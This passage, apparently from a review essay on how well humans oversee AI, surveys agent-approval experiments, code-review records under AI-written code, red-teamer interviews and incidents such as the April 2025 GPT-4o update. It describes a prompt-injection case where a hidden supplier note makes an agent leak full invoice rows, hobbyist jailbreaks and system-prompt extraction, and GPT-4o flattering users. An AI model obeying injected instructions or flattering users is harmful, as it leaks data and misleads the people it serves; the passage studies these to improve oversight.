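Approving a plan is not enough, because the agent may depart from it. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The plan was sound and the recipient is correct, so the user has no reason to refuse unless the approval prompt shows what the file contains.

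They tested four versions of the prompt, each with 20 of their volunteers.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
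| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, but participants clearly approved fewer unsafe commands when the prompt gave more information. These prompts also took longer to answer. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on the last version, compared with 27 on the first, so the last version is practical only if the agent rarely asks for approval.

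Asking people for general rules in advance worked less well. Yan had 35 participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the agent was working. They then blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 59.6% for people whom the system asked about everything. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead. Yan added participants to the group with rules after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people decide better when they decide earlier. Unlike a plan for a task the user has in mind, a rule about spending has to cover purchases that nobody has thought of yet.

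Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live systems. The engineer at Gusto already works this way. He chooses when to start checking, knows what he is protecting and expects that something could go wrong. The 1,053 testers had none of these advantages, and no experiment has yet measured how much people catch when they have them.

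## Records of code review since AI began writing most of the code

Code-hosting platforms record who opened each pull request, who commented on it, who approved it and when the project merged it. Unlike the experiments described so far, these records cover ordinary work on real software. They show how much code people reviewed and how often they left a comment, but not what share of the problems they caught.

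### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed, mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month, and gave them a year to do it. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. It gave the researchers its records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, but took no part in the analysis.

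The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, up from almost none. The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
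| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company had about 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025, so some of these shares fell even though the counts rose. If the starting shares in the table held in early 2025, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65 on this scale, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer left about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

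Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient towards AI-written code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, pull requests labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The lower share of reviewed code is therefore probably due more to the volume of code than to who wrote it.

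Careful review also became slower. Among pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to merging before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall merge times recovered mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review. Late in the period, the company began sending some of those changes through AI review and automatic approval.

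### Why the revert rate stayed flat

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, even though one might expect more faults to get through with fewer people reading the code. The share of pull requests that the company merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%, but this is a poor measure of quality because a lenient reviewer merges good and bad changes alike.

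One explanation is that human reviewers had never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. Half of the pull requests were already being approved without comment before AI wrote much of the code. In the older reviews that Mäntylä and Lassenius examined, three-quarters of the defects reviewers found did not affect the software's visible behavior. If reviewers stop pointing out misleading names and tangled structure, the code becomes harder to change over the years, but developers are unlikely to revert it within a week.

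However, the revert rate could look flat even if reviewers had been catching a fair number of serious faults. Suppose that reviewers check 89% of the code and catch 30% of the faults in it that would lead to a revert, and that the company later reverts 2% of its changes. If the share of code they review falls to 68%, the revert rate rises only to about 2.2%. With a catch rate of 60%, it rises to about 2.5%. Increases that small are easy to miss when the tools, staff and kind of work are all changing too.

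Another explanation is that automated reviewers took over the job. The timing fits, because they began reviewing a larger share of pull requests than humans did within months of the June 2025 announcement. Automated comments might also have led authors to fix faults before a colleague looked, leaving the colleague less to say. But He and colleagues don't report what the automated reviewers found, or whether changes that only a machine had reviewed caused more trouble later, so their records don't show whether automated review successfully replaced human review.

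The harm may also not show up as reverts, because a revert requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change rather than write a repair. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened an estimated 2.6 times as many pull requests to fix bugs as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes may have cleared a backlog of old bugs or repaired new ones in AI-written code. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's list of reported bugs.

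The researchers checked whether developers had to repair their own AI-written code more often. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled change, developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than they were after merging other changes. But they were also about five points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The test leaves out repairs by colleagues and faults that take longer than two weeks to appear, and it doesn't show whether a fix concerned the same files.

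He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion. The growth in bug fixes is a reason to doubt that reverts capture all the harm. The records don't show how much the missing human reviews would have caught. The company also adopted AI enthusiastically and had many new projects, so other companies may have had different results.

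### Who counts as a reviewer in open source

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that people had made with AI agents in popular open-source projects on GitHub with pull requests from the same projects and period that showed no sign of an agent. Of the merged requests made with AI, 79.0% had no review or comment from any person other than the author, compared with 19.8% in the other group.

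The gap was widest among newcomers. The researchers used each project's history to see who had written the code that existed just before the project's first pull request made with AI. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| How much of the existing code the author had written | Merged without outside feedback, made with AI | Merged without outside feedback, no sign of AI |
|---|---:|---:|
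| Top half of contributors | 61% | 15% |
| Bottom half of contributors | 58% | 23% |
| None | 87% | 23% |
| All authors | 79% | 20% |

Gao and colleagues suspect that people with no earlier code in the project mostly used AI for easy jobs that needed little discussion, although one would expect projects to check code from strangers most carefully. They didn't examine the tasks or report who merged the requests. Someone who joined a young project after the cutoff date and wrote most of it with AI would still count as having written none of the existing code. The comparison group probably includes some AI-assisted work, because not every tool leaves a visible mark.

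By contrast, fewer than 2% of the merged pull requests that agents opened from their own accounts lacked human feedback. A likely reason is that the agent is the author of these pull requests, so a comment from the person who gave it the task counts as outside feedback. If that person opens the pull request from their own account, the same comment comes from the author and doesn't count. A developer could therefore read an agent's code with equal care in both cases but be recorded as a reviewer only in the first.

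*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem of definition. The paper mainly builds a theory of code review from blog posts and Reddit discussions, but it starts with the records of 2,860 GitHub projects. In the average project, no human reviewed 34.5% of the pull requests associated with agents, and only the author reviewed another 40.1%. The total, about 75%, is close to the 79% in *On Autopilot?*. For pull requests by people, the corresponding total is 52%, far above the 20% found by Gao and colleagues, so the definition of a reviewer doesn't explain every difference between the two studies.

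### Pooled requests and average projects

Agarwal and colleagues also got very different results from their own data depending on how they combined the projects. When they pooled all merged agent requests, the share without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026. When they calculated the share for each project and averaged those shares over the whole period, they got the 34.5%. But in the median project, the share was near zero every month.

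An invented example shows how this can happen.

| Project | Merged agent requests | Without human review | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| B | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| E | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Across all five projects, 925 of 1,200 requests (77%) had no review. The average of the five projects' shares is 28%, and the median is 0%. Project A determines the pooled figure of 77% because it merges most of the code, but it counts as only one of five projects in the average. The pooled figure is the right one for estimating how much merged agent code nobody reviewed. The median describes what a typical project does, and would stay at 0% however many unreviewed changes project A merged.

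Unreviewed agent code declined across many projects, not just a few large ones. In May 2025, 34% of projects with agent requests merged all of them without human review, but by February 2026 only 13% did. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both can be true if more projects start to review agents' code while each reviewer becomes less thorough.

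Projects that skip reviews also seem to skip them selectively. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of the agents' bug fixes. For changes written by people, the share merged without review stayed between 8% and 14% for every type.

Studies differ on whether pull requests from AI agents draw more review comments than those from humans. Agarwal and colleagues found that half of agent requests drew no review comments, compared with 38% of human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agent requests drew more comments than human ones. Requests from Devin drew far more discussion in that study than those from OpenAI's Codex, so an average for "AI code" depends partly on which agents are in the sample.

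### Comments per thousand lines in AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. This group is narrower but matters more for AI safety. They counted the comments that people left on specific lines of code during review. In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.44 for pull requests with traces of AI use and 1.82 for those without.

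Much of this drop comes from pull requests getting larger. By their counts, the average reviewed pull request without traces of AI grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 in June 2026. The average number of comments on each fell by about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.10, while the number per thousand lines fell by more than half. The line counts also include generated files and copied-in code, which nobody would normally read line by line. Reviewers' attention to code that needed reading may therefore have fallen by less than the rate per thousand lines did.

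The small difference between code with and without traces of AI is hard to interpret, because some of the code without traces was probably AI-written too. The researchers found traces in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period, but some common AI tools leave none, and some ways of merging delete them.

The share of pull requests with any review by another person held up better. For pull requests without traces of AI, it was close to 80% both before and after coding agents spread. In June 2026, the pooled share was 79% for these and 71% for those with traces of AI. When projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors, both shares are 78%, so a few busy projects again account for the gap.

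Forty-two accounts merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call these accounts "fleet operators" and assume they use automation, but didn't check what they submitted. The pooled share of their pull requests that another person reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. Among projects that were active throughout the study, the share was still 44%, so much of the decline came from projects that became active later.

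### Changes that Meta merges without a human reviewer

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change merged by a person contained 106% more lines than a year earlier. Each developer also submitted 51% more changes a month, and Meta attributes over 80% of that increase to AI agents. Together, the two increases imply that each developer produced about three times as many lines. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

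Meta responded with a system called RADAR, which approves and merges some changes without a human reviewer. It first estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident in a running product. For code written by people, only the 5% of changes with the lowest estimated risk normally qualify. For trusted sources of AI-written changes, the limit is 50%, but each source must first go 60 days without causing an incident. An AI reviewer then reads the change and must be highly confident that it is safe.

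RADAR reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it merged were reverted a third as often as all other changes and caused incidents one-fiftieth as often.

RADAR handles the changes least likely to go wrong, so these figures don't show that it reviews better than people. This selection can have a large effect on incident rates. In an example from Meta's description of the risk score, the 10% of changes scored as riskiest might include 60% of those that cause incidents. That 10% would then cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, even if nobody reviewed anything. The results do suggest that Meta can identify a large set of changes for which skipping human review rarely leads to a visible failure. Adams and colleagues all work at Meta, which has an interest in the system's success.

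### Defects in AI-written code

Projects could get by with fewer reviews if AI wrote cleaner code than people do. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) compared functions from more than 17,000 GitHub projects with functions that three AI models wrote from the same descriptions. They checked over 500,000 samples with static analysis tools, which look for suspicious patterns without running the code.

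In Python, the AI models produced on average about 4,000 fewer defective samples than people did, but about 5,000 more with security weaknesses. In Java, they produced about 22,000 more defective samples and 18,000 more with security weaknesses. For example, the AI-written functions more often contained passwords or keys in plain text. These models are old, and nobody had tested or corrected their output, whereas the human code came from published projects. A warning from such a tool also doesn't always indicate a real fault.

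Newer evidence from actual projects is more favourable to AI. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in popular projects contained signs of security weaknesses no more often than people's, and needed no more follow-up work per line. The five agents in the study differed widely, and signs of exposed passwords or keys were four times as common in one agent's code as in another's. People may also give agents small, clearly described tasks, which would make the agents look better than they would on the work people keep for themselves.

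It therefore isn't clear whether a line of AI-written code is more likely to be faulty than a human-written one. Even if the fault rates are the same, a developer who submits three times as many lines also submits three times as many faults. Reviewers would have to catch two-thirds of them to let through only as many as the developer used to submit.

### What the records leave out

Pull request records omit some of the work that AI creates for reviewers. When someone reports a security flaw that doesn't exist, a maintainer may have to study the code to refute the report, but no pull request follows. According to press reports that Agarwal and colleagues cite, curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, closed its bug bounty in January 2026 to stop a flood of worthless AI-written reports. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, compared the flood to an attack that overloads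 a computer with requests. According to the same coverage, AI has also fixed bugs in open-source software.

The records are just as incomplete about how carefully people read the code. The time between opening and approving a pull request can include lunch, meetings and the night. Colleagues may have discussed a change in person or in a chat. A developer may have read an agent's code closely and had it rewritten twice before opening the pull request, which would not show that review. A written comment may concern only a variable's name, or the reviewer may have copied it from a chatbot.

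Agarwal and colleagues built their theory partly because their own records supported opposite conclusions. Their theory treats how deeply reviewers read, how quickly they work and how many faults they find as separate things. Someone who approves a pull request in ten minutes may be an expert who knew the code, a tired reviewer who skimmed it, or someone who left the job to an automated tool. These cases have very different consequences, but the recorded review time is the same.

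### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would directly question the people responsible for a piece of research to test whether they understand it. The auditors would first study the work without telling the team, then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice so that nobody had time to cram. The team would have to explain how the work was designed, how the software behaves and how they interpreted the results, though different members could answer different questions. They wouldn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field knows.

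A team would pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the company would have to pause every release that depended on the work until the team showed that it understood that work. Repeated failures would bring wider restrictions, and teams could appeal. To encourage honesty, the results would not count against anyone in performance reviews.

Auditors could examine only a sample of a company's projects. If teams didn't understand a quarter of the projects, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of exposing at least one. If the share were 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. The calculation is the same as for rare failures in a model, and it assumes that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. For rarer problems, Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors look for warning signs, such as a team whose output triples while its review comments decline.

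They illustrate the method with an invented team whose software ranks AI models after training and automatically passes the best one on to other teams. A colleague has reviewed every pull request, and all the automated tests pass. The team leader tells the auditors that the software leaves out any training run that stops early. When the auditors ask to see where it does so, the team discovers that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished model could therefore have ranked first. Nobody knows whether that has already happened, and the team fails the audit even though its review records look perfect.

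No company has tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues say that the grading rules need to be tested in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access might also hesitate to fail its teams.

A pass wouldn't guarantee sound work either. In a second invented case, an engineer gets a strange test result, reruns the test under different conditions and discards the first result without good reason, never finding out what caused it. The auditors recommend more rigour but pass the team, because the engineer can list the plausible causes, explain the decision not to investigate further and, when questioned, recognise the error of judgement.

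## What testers and reviewers say about their work

Interviews and surveys can show some of what the record of an approved pull request leaves out, such as why the reviewer approved it and what they noticed but chose not to mention. They also reveal people's motives, the obstacles they face, and problems they found that nobody followed up. They can't provide a catch rate, because people can't count the faults they failed to notice. People may also remember checking more carefully than they did, and those with strong feelings about a subject are more likely to volunteer for a study of it.

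### Hobbyists in the first weeks of ChatGPT

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who attacked language models, mostly in their own time. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when formal red teams for language models barely existed. The researchers approached the people who were most active in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. Participants included research scientists, an artist, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems to test their security) and a worker at a cannabis farm.

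Most of the testers did it out of curiosity or for fun. One described wondering whether a model would do something, then spending an hour or two on trial and error. Many were also worried about the technology. One wanted to show that safeguards would fail against a clever opponent, so that nobody would believe OpenAI had its models under control. Others hoped to be hired, or enjoyed the attention when a post spread widely. Testers with these motives probably favour funny or shocking failures over dull ones, such as slightly wrong pension advice.

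Participants disagreed about what counted as success. The professionals looked for ways a model could fail, while hobbyists often just wanted it to obey. They also disagreed about harm. One didn't care whether a model said racist things. Another thought a rude answer in a private chat was harmless, but saw a real problem if people could trick a social media chatbot into insulting strangers. Inie and colleagues add that someone who spends twenty turns provoking a model into abuse is unlikely to be upset by the result, but a model that reveals private information after twenty turns is still dangerous.

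An apparent success can be hard to verify. When a model seems to reveal its secret instructions, an outsider can't easily tell whether it has made them up. One participant got around this by writing the secret instructions himself before attacking the model, so he could compare its answer with the original. Another criticised people who regenerate an answer 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and call the model "12% toxic". That figure applies only to one prompt, which somebody chose because it might provoke a toxic answer.

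Most participants kept only scattered notes of their prompts and the model's answers, and many thought they should have an organised record. The community shared its knowledge mainly through screenshots, so a developer who wanted to repair the faults testers found would have had to search social media for them. Some faults were probably recorded only in a tester's notes.

One professional couldn't remember the team ever failing to make a model misbehave. That suggests the models of the time were easy to break, but it doesn't show that the team found most of their faults. Inie and colleagues left out exact numbers for most opinions because they wanted to map the range of practices, not estimate how common each one was.

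### Pressure on testers inside organisations

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. Some tested models for technology companies or outside clients, five were university researchers, and others were engineers or managers who did testing alongside their main job. More than half had been doing this work for less than a year.

Eleven participants said red teaming started only after the software was built, and four described cases where it started just before release. By then, a serious finding can mean expensive changes and a missed deadline. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the blue team (the people defending the system) win to avoid trouble later.

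Another tester's team made weather prediction software produce false disaster reports, which the leadership at first thought might be entertaining enough to use for promotion. The testers then found a way into the system that let them pause the weather sensors connected to the AI. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw, and the leadership angrily ordered the testers to stop. That may have been sensible if the sensors were in live use, but it left the flaw in place.

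Testers often had little standing to object. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. According to the interviews, a junior employee can learn which findings are unwelcome before writing the report, which is how the conflicts of interest suspected in Feffer's 2024 review can work in practice.

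Organisations also limited what testers looked for. An outside expert on a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would use them. At a social media company, four people divided up a keyword list, and each monitored only their own share. These lists narrowed the testing, as written instructions did in public exercises, but they also served to satisfy regulators. An engineer at an online shopping company said the firm aimed to be "the second least compliant" in its industry, because regulators would probably go after the worst offender.

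Knowing the system well could also narrow the search. One researcher said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to attack it in predictable ways. The expert on the government chatbot said that his manager told the team to skip any attack already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. If that assumption was wrong, the team would have missed a fault that anyone could look up.

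Few testers had studied the people they were supposed to protect. On one therapy app, psychologists helped guide the AI's training, and the standard questionnaires it used were sound. But the psychologists didn't know how people respond when an AI asks the questions, so they did not foresee that users would often be confused or dissatisfied, or that they would lose patience with long questions. When a user taking part in the team's testing showed signs of distress, the team arranged for a human counsellor to follow up.

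Ren and colleagues don't report the managers' side of these stories, and a junior tester may not know why a manager made a decision. The researchers also recruited some participants through other participants, so people with similar complaints may have recommended each other. The study is good evidence that organisations sometimes suppress or ignore what testers find, but it can't show how often this happens, in China or elsewhere.

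### Testing a model for bias against oneself

Some harms are hard to recognise for people who have never experienced them. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Employers, relatives and prospective partners often look down on people from these universities, for which Koreans have a derogatory word, *jibangdae*. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express this prejudice.

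The testers made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. Many drew on their own lives. A private tutor, for example, had heard that parents in one area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He asked ChatGPT to play such a parent interviewing a tutor from a regional university and then making discriminatory remarks about him to a friend. The model added details he hadn't supplied, such as that the tutor looked shabby and would be intimidated by the child.

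Participants also objected to answers that many outsiders might find acceptable. They most often marked an unstated assumption that regional universities or their students were inferior (35 cases). In another 27 cases, they marked answers that described discrimination as a fact without criticising it. Some answers advised students to overcome discrimination by their own efforts, which participants considered harmful because it treated prejudice as something to accept.

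No outsiders did the same task, so the study can't show that members of the group find more problems than other people would. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Members may notice harm that outsiders miss, or they may need less evidence before calling something harmful. Participants rated 14 answers as ambiguous, and several found it hard to tell bias from an accurate but painful description of Korean society.

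### The psychological cost

Participants in the Korean study filled in psychological questionnaires before and after the task. The effect size in the table is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. By a common rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
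| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No clear change | – | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | No clear change | – | 0.708 |

Collective self-esteem is how people feel about a group they belong to and how they think others see it. Its fall is much less certain than the rise in distress, because its p-value of 0.049 only just meets the usual threshold and the researchers tested several scales. However, the interviews also suggest a fall. One participant said that the AI seemed to say what all of society privately thought, which made its insults harder to dismiss than one person's opinion.

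Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a feeling that their future would go badly, and the researchers recommended follow-up support. One participant felt proud of a successful attack but sad about what it produced. Another, whose attacks all failed, felt ashamed of repeatedly trying to get the model to call him inferior. Still, most participants viewed the experience positively and were willing to take part again, and 14 said that 45 minutes was too short.

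The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of attacking the model from the effect of reading insults about one's own group. The researchers also didn't follow up with participants, so the distress may have passed within hours. But they had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, limited the task to one session and had staff trained in counselling psychology monitor it. People who do this work every day without such precautions could fare worse.

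Most companies that Ren and colleagues heard about offered testers no formal psychological support. A tester at the shopping company said the job of checking AI-generated pornography passed from men to women. She said men who complained moved to other work or resigned, and managers thought women were less likely to quit. This is one woman's account of one company, and only two of the 17 participants were women.

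Raters may see even more disturbing material, because they label it in bulk. The same woman said that companies hand much of this work to large outside teams, and another participant compared it to sitting through a psychological experiment for an hour or two. Kim and colleagues cite research that found symptoms similar to post-traumatic stress in commercial content moderators, at levels comparable to those in emergency workers. But moderators do a different job, and Ren and colleagues list no contracted raters among their participants, so their study can't show how raters' pay, time limits and instructions affect their judgements.

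### Who does the work on AI-written code

Code reviewers complain more often about unfairness than about distress. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. About half had reviewed more than 40 pull requests written largely by AI. Of those surveyed, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written code became common in their projects, and 26% called careless AI-written submissions from newcomers a major problem. One respondent said it was unfair for an author to save ten minutes by taking up an hour of the reviewer's time.

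The researchers use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to a reviewer when the author hasn't explained a change, tested it properly or taken responsibility for it. AI makes this debt harder to see, because it can write a fluent description of code that the person submitting it doesn't understand. Respondents' most common reason for postponing or skipping a review of AI-written code was a vague, generic description, which 65% chose.

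Survey respondents also rated how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the automated tests. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for seven of the eight types of change.

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests | 79% | 62% |
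| Rewrite that should not alter what the program does | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The gap is widest for rewrites that should leave the program's behaviour unchanged, perhaps because passing the tests doesn't prove that nothing else has changed. Rahman and colleagues warn that the table may exaggerate the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and, unlike the first, asked about further *human* explanation.

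People may also be stricter in a questionnaire than at work, where asking a colleague for an explanation delays both people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes drew only slightly more comments than other changes.

Respondents gave a reason for the decline in review comments that does not appear in the records. Of the 195 people who gave a substantive answer about communication, 54 said they now wrote more bluntly or taught less when a change came from AI. They were used to explaining their reasoning so that the author would learn, and saw little point in doing so if the author had only pasted in a model's output. Some of the missing comments may therefore have been meant to teach the author rather than to point out faults.

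Of the 200 respondents who described a change in their habits, 125 said they now checked more actively, for example by running the code themselves or reading the tests closely. One said they had stopped skimming tests because AI often writes ones that look thorough but miss the important cases. Newcomers could still earn a proper review by responding professionally to feedback, which 82% of respondents gave great weight, compared with 23% for an active GitHub profile.

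The researchers collected almost 3,900 developers' email addresses, mostly from open-source projects, and also advertised the survey on LinkedIn, but received only 261 responses. Developers who were annoyed by AI-written code may have been more likely to respond. The percentages describe the respondents better than they describe programmers in general.

### How well reviewers think they understand the code

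*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineering managers. The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished it. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells automated code review and benefits if companies believe that human reviewers can't keep up.

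In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. However, 58% said they understood the code's purpose but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the software.

Another survey seems to contradict the 82%. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports on a New Relic study in which most teams said they often release AI-written code without checking it line by line. Both results could be true if many people count a quick read as a manual review. New Relic has its own commercial interest, since it sells monitoring software that customers use to detect faults that reviewers miss.

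Reviewers who lack confidence don't necessarily catch fewer faults. Doubts about their understanding may lead them to read more slowly or ask for help, while a confident reviewer may overlook a fault. To find out how confidence affects the catch rate, a company would at least have to count the faults that reach its users and trace them to the reviews that missed them. In the LeadDev survey, 30% of respondents said their organisation tracked how much AI processing it used, but only 22% said it tracked the defects that got past review.

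## Incidents in which human checks missed or caught a problem

An account of a real incident can cover all four steps from when a problem appears to when someone acts on it: who could have seen the problem, who did, what they said, and who decided what to do and how long it took. Most of these accounts come from the organisations involved or from journalists who saw leaked documents, so they have gaps and sometimes contradict each other.

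### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had several chances to catch this before the release. It ran automated tests of the model's skills and personality, as well as safety tests that mostly looked for harm by malicious users. Experienced employees spent a lot of time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". A small number of ordinary users then tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions.

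Some employees said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about a change in its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

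The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Their approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the A/B test counted the same kind of clicks. Users may reward flattery, much as raters in experiments by Wen and colleagues approved persuasive wrong answers, and the test would then count the flattery as an improvement.

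OpenAI chose to release the update because the numbers were favourable, although a few employees were uneasy about it. It doesn't name the people who made the decision. It finished the release on Friday 25 April and monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday, it could see that the model wasn't working as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

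OpenAI failed more in acting on the problem than in noticing it. Testers with the right experience sensed something wrong before the release, and the company knew what they had said when it decided to go ahead. Willison considers this the biggest mistake, because OpenAI trusted automated tests and user trials over its own testers. But the testers had noticed a symptom without identifying the fault, and a manager can do much less with a report that a model "feels slightly off" than with, for example, a finding that it agreed with nine out of ten false claims.

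The decision also looks worse in hindsight than it may have at the time. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. For example, suppose that five in every 100 updates have a serious fault of this kind, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Cancelling every update they felt uneasy about would stop four faulty updates and 19 sound ones.

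OpenAI could have delayed the release for a few days to find out what was bothering the testers, which would have been much less disruptive than cancelling it. It could have asked them for examples and measured how often the new version gave in to users who were wrong. The company has since said that the testers had noticed something its other tests missed, and that releasing the update was the wrong decision.

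In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the incident, OpenAI promised more ways for users to test models before release. In a longer account on 2 May, it said it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase "in some cases". Both posts appeared within about a week of the release, so they show what OpenAI intended but not what it later did. The alpha plan is also hard to check, because OpenAI could fulfil it by running one such phase for one model.

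An opt-in phase might not have caught this fault, because people who volunteer to try a model early may like being flattered as much as the users in the A/B test did. Their comments would help more than their clicks, since volunteers can describe what is wrong in a comment.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in a single week. During one six-hour incident, customers couldn't check out, open their account information or see prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) compares what journalists found in internal documents with Amazon's public explanation.

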